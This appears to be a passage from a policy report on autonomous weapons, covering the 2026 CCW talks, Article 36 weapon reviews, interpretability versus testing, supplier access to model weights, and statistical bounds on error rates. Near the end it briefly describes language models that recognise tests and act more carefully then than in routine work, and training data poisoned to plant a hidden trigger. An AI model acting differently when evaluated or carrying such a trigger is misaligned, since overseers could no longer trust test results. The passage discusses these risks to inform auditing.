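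All four ideas were in the text by the summer. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed a paragraph in the July draft that applied them to how the weapons operate and function. It considered that this paragraph and the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects together put the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice. In 2021 it had similarly called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under that wording, people must be able to explain the weapon's effects, although the word "explain" makes it sound more demanding than the December draft.

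The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to prohibit those that target people. It gave the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day. The bus is a lawful target while they use it and a civilian object once they return it, but it looks the same either way. An image-recognition network therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however well its developers understand the network.

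### Four disputed words

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed removing "adequate" from the paragraph with the four terms and requiring that a weapon's effects, as well as its operation, be predictable. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records delegations' responses.

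Russia objected that it did not know what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them in practice. It offered to work on definitions but would not accept the terms without them. Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the terms. Its delegate argued that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can anticipate its behaviour (predictability), and that this judgement is useful only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). The delegate said traceability and explainability matter afterwards, because without them nobody can hold individuals accountable or investigate effectively.

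The first half of Pakistan's argument seems right, and one can derive the six questions from the Protocol by similar reasoning. The second half is too strong, because the judges in the Martić case established responsibility without explaining why a particular rocket landed where it did. An investigator may need more explanation than those judges did if the munition hits a bus and the developer, the operator and the staff who prepared the assistant's reports all blame one another.

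Russia's complaint about vagueness had some merit, and states friendlier to the text shared part of it. According to the United Nations transcript of that day's next meeting, Australia noted that the terms have separate technical meanings and wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" restored. For Australia, a system had to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Singapore also supported a qualifier. A rule requiring perfect predictability would prohibit even artillery, because no weapon is perfectly predictable.

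The British delegate pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. She explained that "traceable" usually means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the history of its data and the "decision logic" behind its outputs, not being able to trace a strike to an accountable person. She suggested dropping the word and instead requiring that a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use.

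The United States had a different concern, about the paragraph banning weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Its delegate could work with both concepts but thought the paragraph was unclear and did not want a new prohibition where existing ones already applied. If existing law already forbids attacks with such weapons, as the ICRC also holds, removing the paragraph would not make them lawful, but a commander without a lawyer at hand would lose a useful statement of the rule.

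On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that required states to ensure that people can understand a weapon, rather than that they do. He explained in the United Nations transcript that actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The change moves some of the burden away from the state. Under the December wording, a state falls short if its commander launches the munition without knowing that its network learned mostly from summer photographs. Under the revised wording, the state might have done enough if the commander could have read that fact in a manual.

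### The last day

Three weeks after the session, news agencies reported that American and Russian diplomats had removed the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. These reports all rely on a *Washington Post* article of 26 September, which drew on documents and three people familiar with the closed meetings. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the article, adds that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. The delegations also removed a reference to ethical considerations and a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The American and Russian foreign ministries and the United Nations did not answer the newspaper's questions.

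Some independent evidence supports the story. Russia had openly objected to predictability two days earlier. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the two countries made diplomats doubt the talks would succeed. It is less certain who proposed which deletion, and the summary of the *Post* article does not cover what happened to "traceable" and "explainable".

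Despite the deletions, commanders must still foresee a weapon's effects, because that duty comes from the Protocol and customary law. The deletions removed a demand that the state supply a weapon whose effects can be foreseen. That would have helped the brigade commander, who cannot retrain the network and has at most a few days to ask about it. The provision on reviewing targets would have been harder to apply to the munition, which finds its target truck only after launch.

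The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, officially dated 4 September. The December draft had defined the weapons as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, but the report defines them as components "operating together" that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording could cover parts of a wider network merely because they may feed into an autonomous weapon's targeting. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. On Sari's reading, the assistant might count as part of the weapon and need a legal review along with the munition. The report would still not cover a decision-support system that sends its proposals only to people who then choose and strike the targets themselves.

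In the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair also explained how the group understood the definition's exception for weapons that attack a specific group of targets. It means a group that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that chooses which objects to attack within a class of targets still falls under the definition. The definition therefore covers a weapon carrying out the brigade's order to attack any military truck inside the rectangle, but it might not cover one ordered to attack a single convoy that the staff had already located.

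### The Review Conference

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in November, where states had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The ICRC had said the same of the stronger July draft. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

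The Geneva talks did not produce a mandate to negotiate binding rules on AI weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how two days of bargaining weakened a proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". In the early hours of 21 November, the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. Until then, a commander's duties come from existing law and national orders.

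### Functional understanding, with a few exceptions

At the September session, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called for users to have an "adequate functional understanding" of autonomous weapons. The phrase also describes what most of the official texts require. A user with this understanding knows what the munition attacks, where it works and how it fails, but need not know how the network arrives at its score. The naval officer in the LessWrong reply to Maoz understands a Tomahawk in this way. The coalition wants far stricter rules than the United States does, but even it did not ask for more than a functional understanding.

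A few of the texts come closer to addressing a model's internal workings, but none of these requires a commander to know how a network computes its answers. The American traceability principle covers data sources and design procedures, so applying it would show that the munition's network learned from summer photographs, but not necessarily whether the network relies on canvas roofs or dirt tracks. The British policy of 2022 requires developers to include ways of interpreting a system in its design, which could cover interpretability tools, but it allows an audit of the outputs instead. In the Geneva debate, the closest reference to a model's internal workings was the British delegate's mention of "decision logic" when she explained "traceability", a word she was proposing to remove.

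Developers could also meet a requirement for explainable outputs with little effort. The British proposal did not require an explanation to match how the model produced its output, so a developer could add a paragraph of plausible reasons to each of the assistant's rectangles and claim to comply. The commander would be no better able to predict the assistant's next mistake. Requiring a weapon to be "adequately predictable" is more useful in this respect, because testers can check predictions against what the weapon does.

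Even a functional understanding may require someone other than the commander to examine the system's internals, particularly when tests do not cover the conditions of an attack. That person would need access to them. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye, which exports armed drones, put on record that the text creates no new obligations, should not lead to a binding instrument, and does not require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. A government that buys a munition on those terms can test how many trucks the munition recognises in snow, but its engineers cannot trace what the network was responding to unless the contract also provides the network's weights.

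## Deciding what evidence to demand before a weapon is adopted

A government can most easily demand the weights of a munition's AI model, or any other evidence about the weapon, before it signs the contract. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a review at about the same stage. The state must determine whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC reproduces the article with its 2006 guide to such reviews. The article does not specify what evidence the state needs, so the reviewer of an AI weapon has to decide whether a good test record is enough or whether somebody must also find out how the model produces its results.

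### What the reviewer has to settle

The duty to review a new weapon begins when a ministry starts studying it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that a light review is enough at that stage and that reviewers usually examine the weapon more closely once development begins. A ministry that buys a finished weapon has to review it too, and can't rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another state's review. The brigade's government would have to review the munition even if three allies already used it.

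More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 estimate cited by Buchan. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it to. Buchan thinks every state must at least check a weapon before fielding it, because customary law requires states to ensure respect for IHL. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) go further in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, saying that Article 36 itself arguably reflects customary law.

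States can choose who reviews a weapon. Some have standing committees, and in principle even a commander in the field could conduct a review with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a review in the field would work for AI, since neither the commander nor the adviser is likely to have the technical knowledge or a way to consult people who do. Reviewers have to understand the training procedure and the test results well enough to question the engineers about them, though they need not be engineers themselves.

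The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not possible misuse. A specific treaty may ban the weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. Otherwise, the reviewer applies general rules such as the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons, and whether the weapon is lawful then often depends on the circumstances. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. For the brigade's munition, the checklist might require daylight, roads free of snow and few civilian lorries.

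The engineers have to convince the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, Buchan writes, the reviewer may have to restrict the system to defensive use, stable surroundings or direct human control, and may reject it if such restrictions are impossible or inadequate. On this view, a supplier that withholds evidence should expect a narrower approval.

### Software that only proposes

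The munition is clearly a weapon. The assistant is harder to classify because it only proposes a rectangle and an hour. Buchan would review it as a means of warfare, a category that includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts three Israeli systems from the war in Gaza in this category: Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups; Gospel, which identifies structures as targets; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. People make the final decisions, but the software helps them find whom and what to attack. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate falls outside the category.

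American reviewers examine only weapons and weapon systems, so they would have to decide whether the assistant is an integral part of one. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, as a weapon system because nothing interrupts the sequence from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. In the brigade's case, the commander interrupts that sequence to read the proposal and decide. An American reviewer might therefore examine the munition and leave out the assistant, although a missed report about a market could kill as many people as a fault in the network.

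In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja warn against deciding such cases by definitions. They prefer to ask what the software does and whether international law regulates that function. This seems the better approach, because the rules on verifying targets apply to the brigade's attack whatever lawyers call the assistant.

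A review of the software alone can miss dangers that come from how it is used. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have met the formal criteria of Article 36, and that the difficulty lies more in how the military used them, at a speed and scale that made compliance harder. Whoever reviews the assistant should therefore also ask how many proposals the staff will receive each day and how long they will have to check each one.

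### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 applies to new weapons, and states differ on when a modification creates one. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. Under this test, software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to attack an enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. Belgium reviews a weapon again if an accessory or other modification alters its function, according to an officer quoted on the ICRC's law and policy blog. The British ministry promises a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, though Buchan does not think the law requires continuous review.

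It is easier to judge whether a change is material for an accessory than for a network. If the developer retrains the munition's network on 5,000 winter photographs, nearly every weight may change a little while the code and the camera stay the same. The developer may sincerely describe this as an improvement in snow. But nobody can tell from the size of the changes whether the network has become worse at distinguishing a dairy lorry from an army truck in July. The practical solution is to keep a fixed set of test pictures, run the old and new versions on it, and compare the results for every condition in the approval. If the false-alarm rate on summer roads has risen from 3 to 5 per cent, the update is material however small it looked. (A weapon that goes on learning in the field is harder still, because each review has to cover whatever it might learn before the next one.)

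Sometimes a military changes how it uses a system without changing the software. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, a tool for analysing video that its operators later repurposed for targeting. A reviewer who approved it for video analysis would not have assessed it for targeting. Goussac and Liivoja add that buying some AI systems is more like buying a service than buying goods, because suppliers keep changing the systems. A single review at the time of purchase would not cover those later changes.

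### The case for knowing the mechanism, and the case against

Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that a state could violate IHL by using fully opaque AI, which offers no way to interpret how it gets from inputs to outputs. Armed forces want AI most for complicated and changing places such as cities, where programmers can't write adequate rules by hand, so they turn to machine learning and lose transparency. IHL depends on foresight. Tests give an estimate of reliability, but nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. After a wrongful strike, the state has to find the cause and prevent a repeat, which is difficult if no one can tell what the model responded to.

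Kwik and van Engers also concede points that narrow their conclusion. They accept that IHL does not explicitly ban opaque AI or require perfect accuracy. They think a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation at hand, and that knowing how inputs affect its behaviour would probably be enough. Testers can learn a good deal about that without examining the network's internals, for example by showing it the same truck on different roads. The argument therefore establishes that someone must be able to foresee what the weapon will do, but not quite that thorough testing can never provide that foresight.

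The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, thinks that military bodies overrate explanations. Soldiers who use a weapon need to predict when it will work and when it won't, and they can learn this without knowing why. Explanations produced in flight are no use if nobody is supervising the weapon, and a list drawn up beforehand of everything that might influence it would be too long to use. A bad explanation can also mislead a supervisor. Wood cites an image-recognition model that, given a photograph of a dog, produced almost the same heat map as evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute". Officers might also treat explainability as a formality and neglect the training of crews. Wood blames poor teamwork and misplaced confidence in the ship's system for the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, which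 killed 290 people, and thinks a more transparent system would not have helped.

These positions conflict less over legal reviews than over what soldiers need in combat. Wood accepts that insight into a system's reasons is valuable to designers and troubleshooters before and after its use, and legal reviews take place before use. Kwik and van Engers want developers to build interpretability in early and do not expect commanders to analyse algorithms under fire. The objection about long lists applies more to explanations of individual decisions than to mechanistic findings, which can be as short as "the network relies on dirt tracks" and still be relevant to every attack the munition makes.

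A reviewer may still have to decide whether to refuse a weapon that performs well when nobody knows why it does. Buchan worries that, without a technical explanation, a weapon's record of telling combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". Ten thousand correct answers are probably not luck, but the network may have reached them by relying on some feature of the test, such as brown ground under every army truck, that will be missing in the attack.

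### Drugs, dogs and soldiers

Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands. Lithium has been used to treat bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still debate how it works. Regulators approve a drug mainly because patients who took it in controlled trials did better than those who did not, and this seems a good precedent for judging weapons by performance. Trial results apply to later patients because their bodies are much like those of the people in the trial. Even so, knowing the mechanism sometimes saves lives. The hay-fever drug terfenadine had been on sale for years before doctors linked it to rare and occasionally fatal heart problems. Researchers found that a liver enzyme normally breaks the drug down and that certain other medicines block the enzyme. Doctors could then warn patients not to take terfenadine with any medicine that blocks the enzyme, even if that combination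 had not yet harmed anyone.

Wood prefers the comparison with an assault dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who has trained with it can predict what it will do and often knows when it is about to misbehave. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, and doubts that a stranger could learn to do so from a written description. The comparison might suit the assistant, if the same staff officers worked with it every day. It suits the munition badly, because each one flies only once. Crews can get to know the type in simulations, but the munition gives no warning comparable to a dog's sniffing before it dives at a bus. An update can also replace the network overnight with one that behaves differently, and the change may be harder to notice than a change of dog.

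Soldiers are opaque too. Wood observes that a commander who sends them into an unmapped tunnel doesn't know exactly what they will do. But long experience of other people justifies expecting a soldier who can recognise an army truck in summer to recognise it in snow, and nobody has comparable grounds for expecting this of a network. Different soldiers also make different mistakes, while every munition in a batch carries the same network and will make the same mistake.

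In all these cases, people have some reason beyond the test record to expect past performance to continue, and a weapons reviewer needs such a reason too.

### When to ask for more than test results

Knowledge of the mechanism is most useful when the conditions will change. Suppose the brigade's government wants to approve the munition for a region whose roads no tester has photographed. If engineers have traced the network's score to canvas roofs, the reviewer can ask whether army trucks there have them and whether farmers' trucks do too. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, expected a similar benefit from the Pentagon's early research on explanations. Explanations would show testers which cues a weapon used and how it dealt with unfamiliar ones, though they would not make it better at distinguishing civilians.

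A related problem is that the enemy can adapt. Once it works out that canvas roofs attract the munition, it can remove them from its own trucks or fit them to civilian ones. Buchan mentions that a school bus could be altered so that a system mistakes it for a military transport. Old test results do not cover tricks that nobody had thought of, but a reviewer who knows which cues the network uses can have testers try the obvious ones. An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the network responds to a hidden mark. Ordinary test pictures would not expose this, because none of them bear the mark.

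Rare failures are hard to find by testing alone, because the rarer the failure, the more pictures testers need. Interpretability can suggest where to search. If researchers find that low sun on a wet tarpaulin produces the same pattern inside the model as a canvas roof, testers can photograph civilian lorries at dawn after rain instead of collecting another 100,000 pictures at random.

Language models such as the assistant may recognise or suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This is hardly a concern for the munition's network. A model that recognises a test might check the dates of reports more carefully during the test than in routine work, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Evidence from inside the model might reveal it, and researchers have begun to compare auditors who have access to a model's internals with auditors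 who do not.

A mechanistic finding can't replace testing in any of these situations. It may be incomplete or mistaken, so the reviewer should treat it as a prediction for testers to check. Reviewers also shouldn't always demand one. If the munition will fly only over a desert track that resembles the test range, good test results are probably enough, and insisting on more could keep out a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the alternative. Kwik and van Engers acknowledge this drawback, since a more transparent model may perform less well. The reviewer has much better reason to ask what the network responds to if the munition will fly over a road into a town, against an enemy with months to experiment.

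### Relying on other people's knowledge

The commander does not need to know any of this first-hand. Artillery officers use firing tables that other people calculated, and pilots depend on mechanics. According to the UK Government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), one purpose of legal reviews is to assure commanders that their weapons are lawful.

That assurance is not enough for a particular attack, because the reviewer has approved the munition for certain conditions and only the commander can find out whether tomorrow's road meets them. Kwik and van Engers describe what can happen when experts' knowledge does not reach users. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Its developers had paid too little attention to finding flaws during design, so the operators did not know about weaknesses they could have guarded against.

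A commander can reasonably rely on experts who have seen the relevant evidence and whose conclusions do not depend on the seller, provided they also pass on the limits of their findings. The commander needs to know the conditions of the approval, the error rates in those conditions, the known weaknesses and the version of the software that the experts examined. With this information, the commander can also recognise when to consult them again. Participants in an expert meeting that Buchan cites similarly said that users and their legal advisers must know which conditions a review covered to recognise when the weapon needs another one.

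The commander should also hear what the reviewer could not establish, which is easily left out of a report. Suppose the supplier refused to describe its training pictures, and the reviewer, having no evidence about dusk, didn't mention it. The commander may then assume that the munition works at dusk. One sentence saying that nobody has tested it at dusk would prevent this.

### What the reviewer needs to see

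A reviewer who wants more than the supplier's own test report needs several kinds of access.

| Access | What it allows | Common obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Tracing what the model responds to and searching for hidden triggers | Trade secrets; models that run only on the supplier's computers |
| Training data, or a detailed record of it | Finding gaps, such as missing winter pictures, and checking that the test pictures were not also used in training | Trade secrets; military classification |
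| A frozen version | Confirming that the brigade receives the same model that the testers examined | Suppliers that update a model without asking |
| Change records | Deciding whether an update needs a new review | Contracts that do not require them |

Goussac and Liivoja point out that the company that makes a weapon may hold extensive performance data that would help a reviewer, but that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent it from sharing them. The company's caution is understandable, since anyone who has the weights can copy the product. As a compromise, the ministry's engineers could examine the weights on the company's premises without taking a copy, or an independent laboratory could examine them under a confidentiality agreement. Assaad and Dorsey want states to demand proof of compliance from suppliers as a condition of purchase, and the purchase contract could also set the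 terms of access.

Military secrecy can also prevent a supplier from correcting faults, because its engineers may lack the clearance to see the drone footage on which their network failed. Buchan notes that states also tend to keep their reviews confidential, which leads to some reviews being less thorough than others and makes outsiders doubt their rigor. An ally buying the same munition may have to rediscover its weaknesses.

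Hosted models restrict a reviewer most. They run on the supplier's computers and exchange only text with the customer, so the reviewer can test them but can't look inside. An engineer with a copy of the weights can compute a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if any weight does, and check it again before an attack. With a hosted model, the ministry has to trust the supplier that the model hasn't changed. A contract can require the supplier to keep one version available and announce any change, or to install the model on the ministry's own machines.

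The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, shows that a supplier can keep considerable power over a model after a military has adopted it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, demanded terms permitting all lawful uses. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and in March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

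A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to Bot Mutiny, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed the kind of national-security risk the procurement law covers. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

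The dispute was about permitted uses, not a reviewer's access, but it would affect a review of the brigade's assistant. If the assistant ran on a model with similar terms, lawyers would first have to settle whether choosing a rectangle for the munition counted as autonomous warfare. If the ministry then had 180 days to replace the model, the new one would need its own tests and review, because evidence about how the old model handled outdated reports would not apply to it.

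## Measuring behaviour by testing

Before a commander can rely on the munition, testers have to measure how often its network is wrong. They usually begin with stored pictures, continue in simulation and finish with flights over a test range. The later tests are more realistic but allow far fewer trials, and the number of trials limits how low an error rate testers can demonstrate.

### From stored pictures to the range

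A computer can run 10,000 labelled photographs of trucks through the brigade's network in minutes, and testers can then count the errors separately for snow, dusk or each make of truck. The count means little if the developer has already tuned the network on the same photographs. The US *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing, therefore requires four separate sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it with another. They share a third set with the testers, so that both sides measure the model consistently. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which must represent real operations and contain both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

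The manual calls for accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, precision is the share of the model's matches that are really military, and recall is the share of military objects that it finds. Precision can mislead a commander because it depends on the mix of vehicles. The brigade's network had a precision of only 38 per cent on the daytime road, but would reach 97 per cent on a test set with equal numbers of army and civilian trucks. The commander should ask for the recall and the false-alarm rate, which do not change merely because the mix of vehicles changes.

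Tests on stored pictures examine the network without the rest of the weapon. In the munition, the network may run in a compressed form on a small chip and receive images from a shaking camera. The manual requires testers to examine the model together with the other components and the crew, and much of this work takes place in simulation. These simulations can combine real crews and equipment with people in simulators and forces that exist only in software. Testers can jam the radio link or send a simulated school bus under the munition a thousand times without endangering anyone. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a United Nations catalogue of realistic situations in which forces might use autonomous weapons, could give them ideas for tests. However, the network may respond differently to a simulated lorry than to a real one, so testers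 have to repeat some simulated runs outdoors and compare the results.

In a field trial, the actual munition flies over real vehicles in whatever weather there is. Field trials provide the best evidence that the parts work together, and they can reveal faults that nobody thought to simulate, such as dust on the lens. They are also slow and expensive.

Under the manual, testers also have to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, even when it leaves its expected limits, and whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For the munition, testers might show operators fifty recorded approaches, pause each one before the dive and ask what will happen next. This would directly measure the foresight that the law expects.

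Testing should continue after the weapon enters service. The manual calls for monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and for ways to return to an earlier version if performance drops. A Department of Defense guidebook (2025) on the earlier, developmental tests of autonomous systems adds runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the system during use and intervenes when it leaves safe limits.

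### The Pentagon's test office

These rules are recent. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and recommended putting a senior official in charge of the work. The Pentagon issued its manual in December 2024. It mainly covers models that, like the munition's network, learn from labelled examples, and it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore doesn't cover the language-model assistant that proposes the rectangle.

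Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office that oversees operational testing. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025 and 30 in June. The number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*, the cuts also halted the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for the office. That stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months, according to GAO.

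The remaining staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were now more likely to reach troops. This warning came from people whose office had been cut, and the auditors did not count faulty weapons. The office also sees little of the fastest programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office's list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. The armed services still run their own tests, but an independent office is better placed to object when a test was too easy.

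Policy since then has favoured speed. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding. A new board can waive non-statutory requirements, which presumably include much of the manual. The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to be in military use within 30 days of public release, on the view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

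Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers had to go, but object that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity for evaluation to match. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to provide it. Kane and Chaudhry also think that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office, one of the bodies that might do this work, had filled three of its ten positions in February. The department counted 378 uses of AI that same month, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

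Thirty days can be enough to test a new model if the test already exists. A ministry that has collected 3,000 old intelligence files with known answers can run a new version of the assistant on them overnight, but collecting and checking the files takes more than a month.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the network mistakes a civilian lorry for a military truck with probability *p*, and testers show it *n* civilian lorries, each drawn independently from the kind of traffic the munition will meet. The probability that it gets all of them right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A network that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of a perfect score on 100 lorries, so such a score is weak evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

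Testers usually ask which error rate would make a clean run so unlikely that it would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
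| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of lying below the bound from any one test. Mistakes during the test raise the bound. For example, 30 mistakes in 1,000 lorries give a measured rate of 3 per cent and an upper bound of about 4 per cent.

Even an expensive trial of twenty launches over a range, all of them successful, would be compatible with a munition that fails on average once in eight launches. Testing the network on stored pictures is the only practical way to reach the bottom row of the table. The commander then has a low upper bound on the network's failure rate and a much higher one for the whole weapon, and should not quote the network's bound as if it applied to the weapon.

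Even 3,000 pictures without an error provide limited evidence about particular conditions. If testers divide them equally among four seasons, three kinds of light and five types of lorry, they have 50 pictures for each combination. The upper bound on the error rate is then 5.8 per cent for a dairy lorry at dusk in winter, compared with 0.1 per cent for the whole collection. Engineers can argue that the combinations are similar enough for results from one to be evidence about another, but they need more than the 50 pictures to support that argument.

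### Three hundred pictures from ten flights

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but pictures from one flight are not. They show the same road in the same light, often with the same lorries. A network that is right about a lorry in one frame will probably be right about it in the next, so the second frame adds little evidence.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation *ρ*. It is 0 if the results within a flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if every picture from a flight gives the same result. With *k* flights of *m* pictures each, the number of independent pictures that would be worth as much is approximately

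*n*_eff = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

If a test uses 300 pictures, 30 from each of ten flights, with a correlation of 0.2 between pictures from the same flight, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. The 300 pictures are therefore equivalent to about 44 independent ones. If the network makes no mistakes, the upper bound on its error rate is about 6.6 per cent. A tester who ignored the correlation would have reported 1 per cent.

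Taking more pictures on the same flights hardly lowers the bound. As *m* grows, the effective number approaches *k*/*ρ*, which here is 50, so ten flights can never bring the bound below about 5.8 per cent. The testers can lower it further by adding flights. At 30 pictures per flight, they would need 68 flights, preferably on different roads and days, to support a bound of 1 per cent.

The formula is an approximation, and it is harder to apply when every answer is correct, because the results then contain no information about how mistakes cluster. Testers have to take the correlation from earlier tests in which the network did make mistakes. If they have none, the cautious choice is to count each flight as one trial. Ten flights without a mistake then support an upper bound of only 26 per cent on the error rate. A test report should therefore state how many flights, places and days the pictures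 came from, as well as the number of pictures.

### When the road differs from the test

These bounds apply only to traffic like that in the test, but some differences are easy to correct for. Suppose the network mistakes 10 per cent of dairy lorries and 1 per cent of other lorries for military trucks. If a tenth of the lorries in the test were dairy lorries, the overall false-alarm rate was 1.9 per cent. Near a village where half the lorries are dairy lorries, it will be 5.5 per cent, which a staff officer can work out without another test. The calculation is possible only because testers recorded the results by lorry type and dairy lorries still look the same to the camera as they did in the test.

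Distribution shift is harder to handle when the pictures themselves change. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Testers have no formula for calculating the model's error rate in the desert from its error rate in forests.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) measured such losses in satellite images as part of *WILDS*, a collection of tests for distribution shift. They trained networks to recognise how people use buildings and land. On new images from the same years as the training images, accuracy was about 60 per cent overall and 58 per cent in the worst region. On images from later years, it fell to 53 per cent overall and to 32 per cent in Africa, the worst region. A ministry that looked only at the overall figure would have seen a modest decline and missed how poorly the networks performed in Africa.

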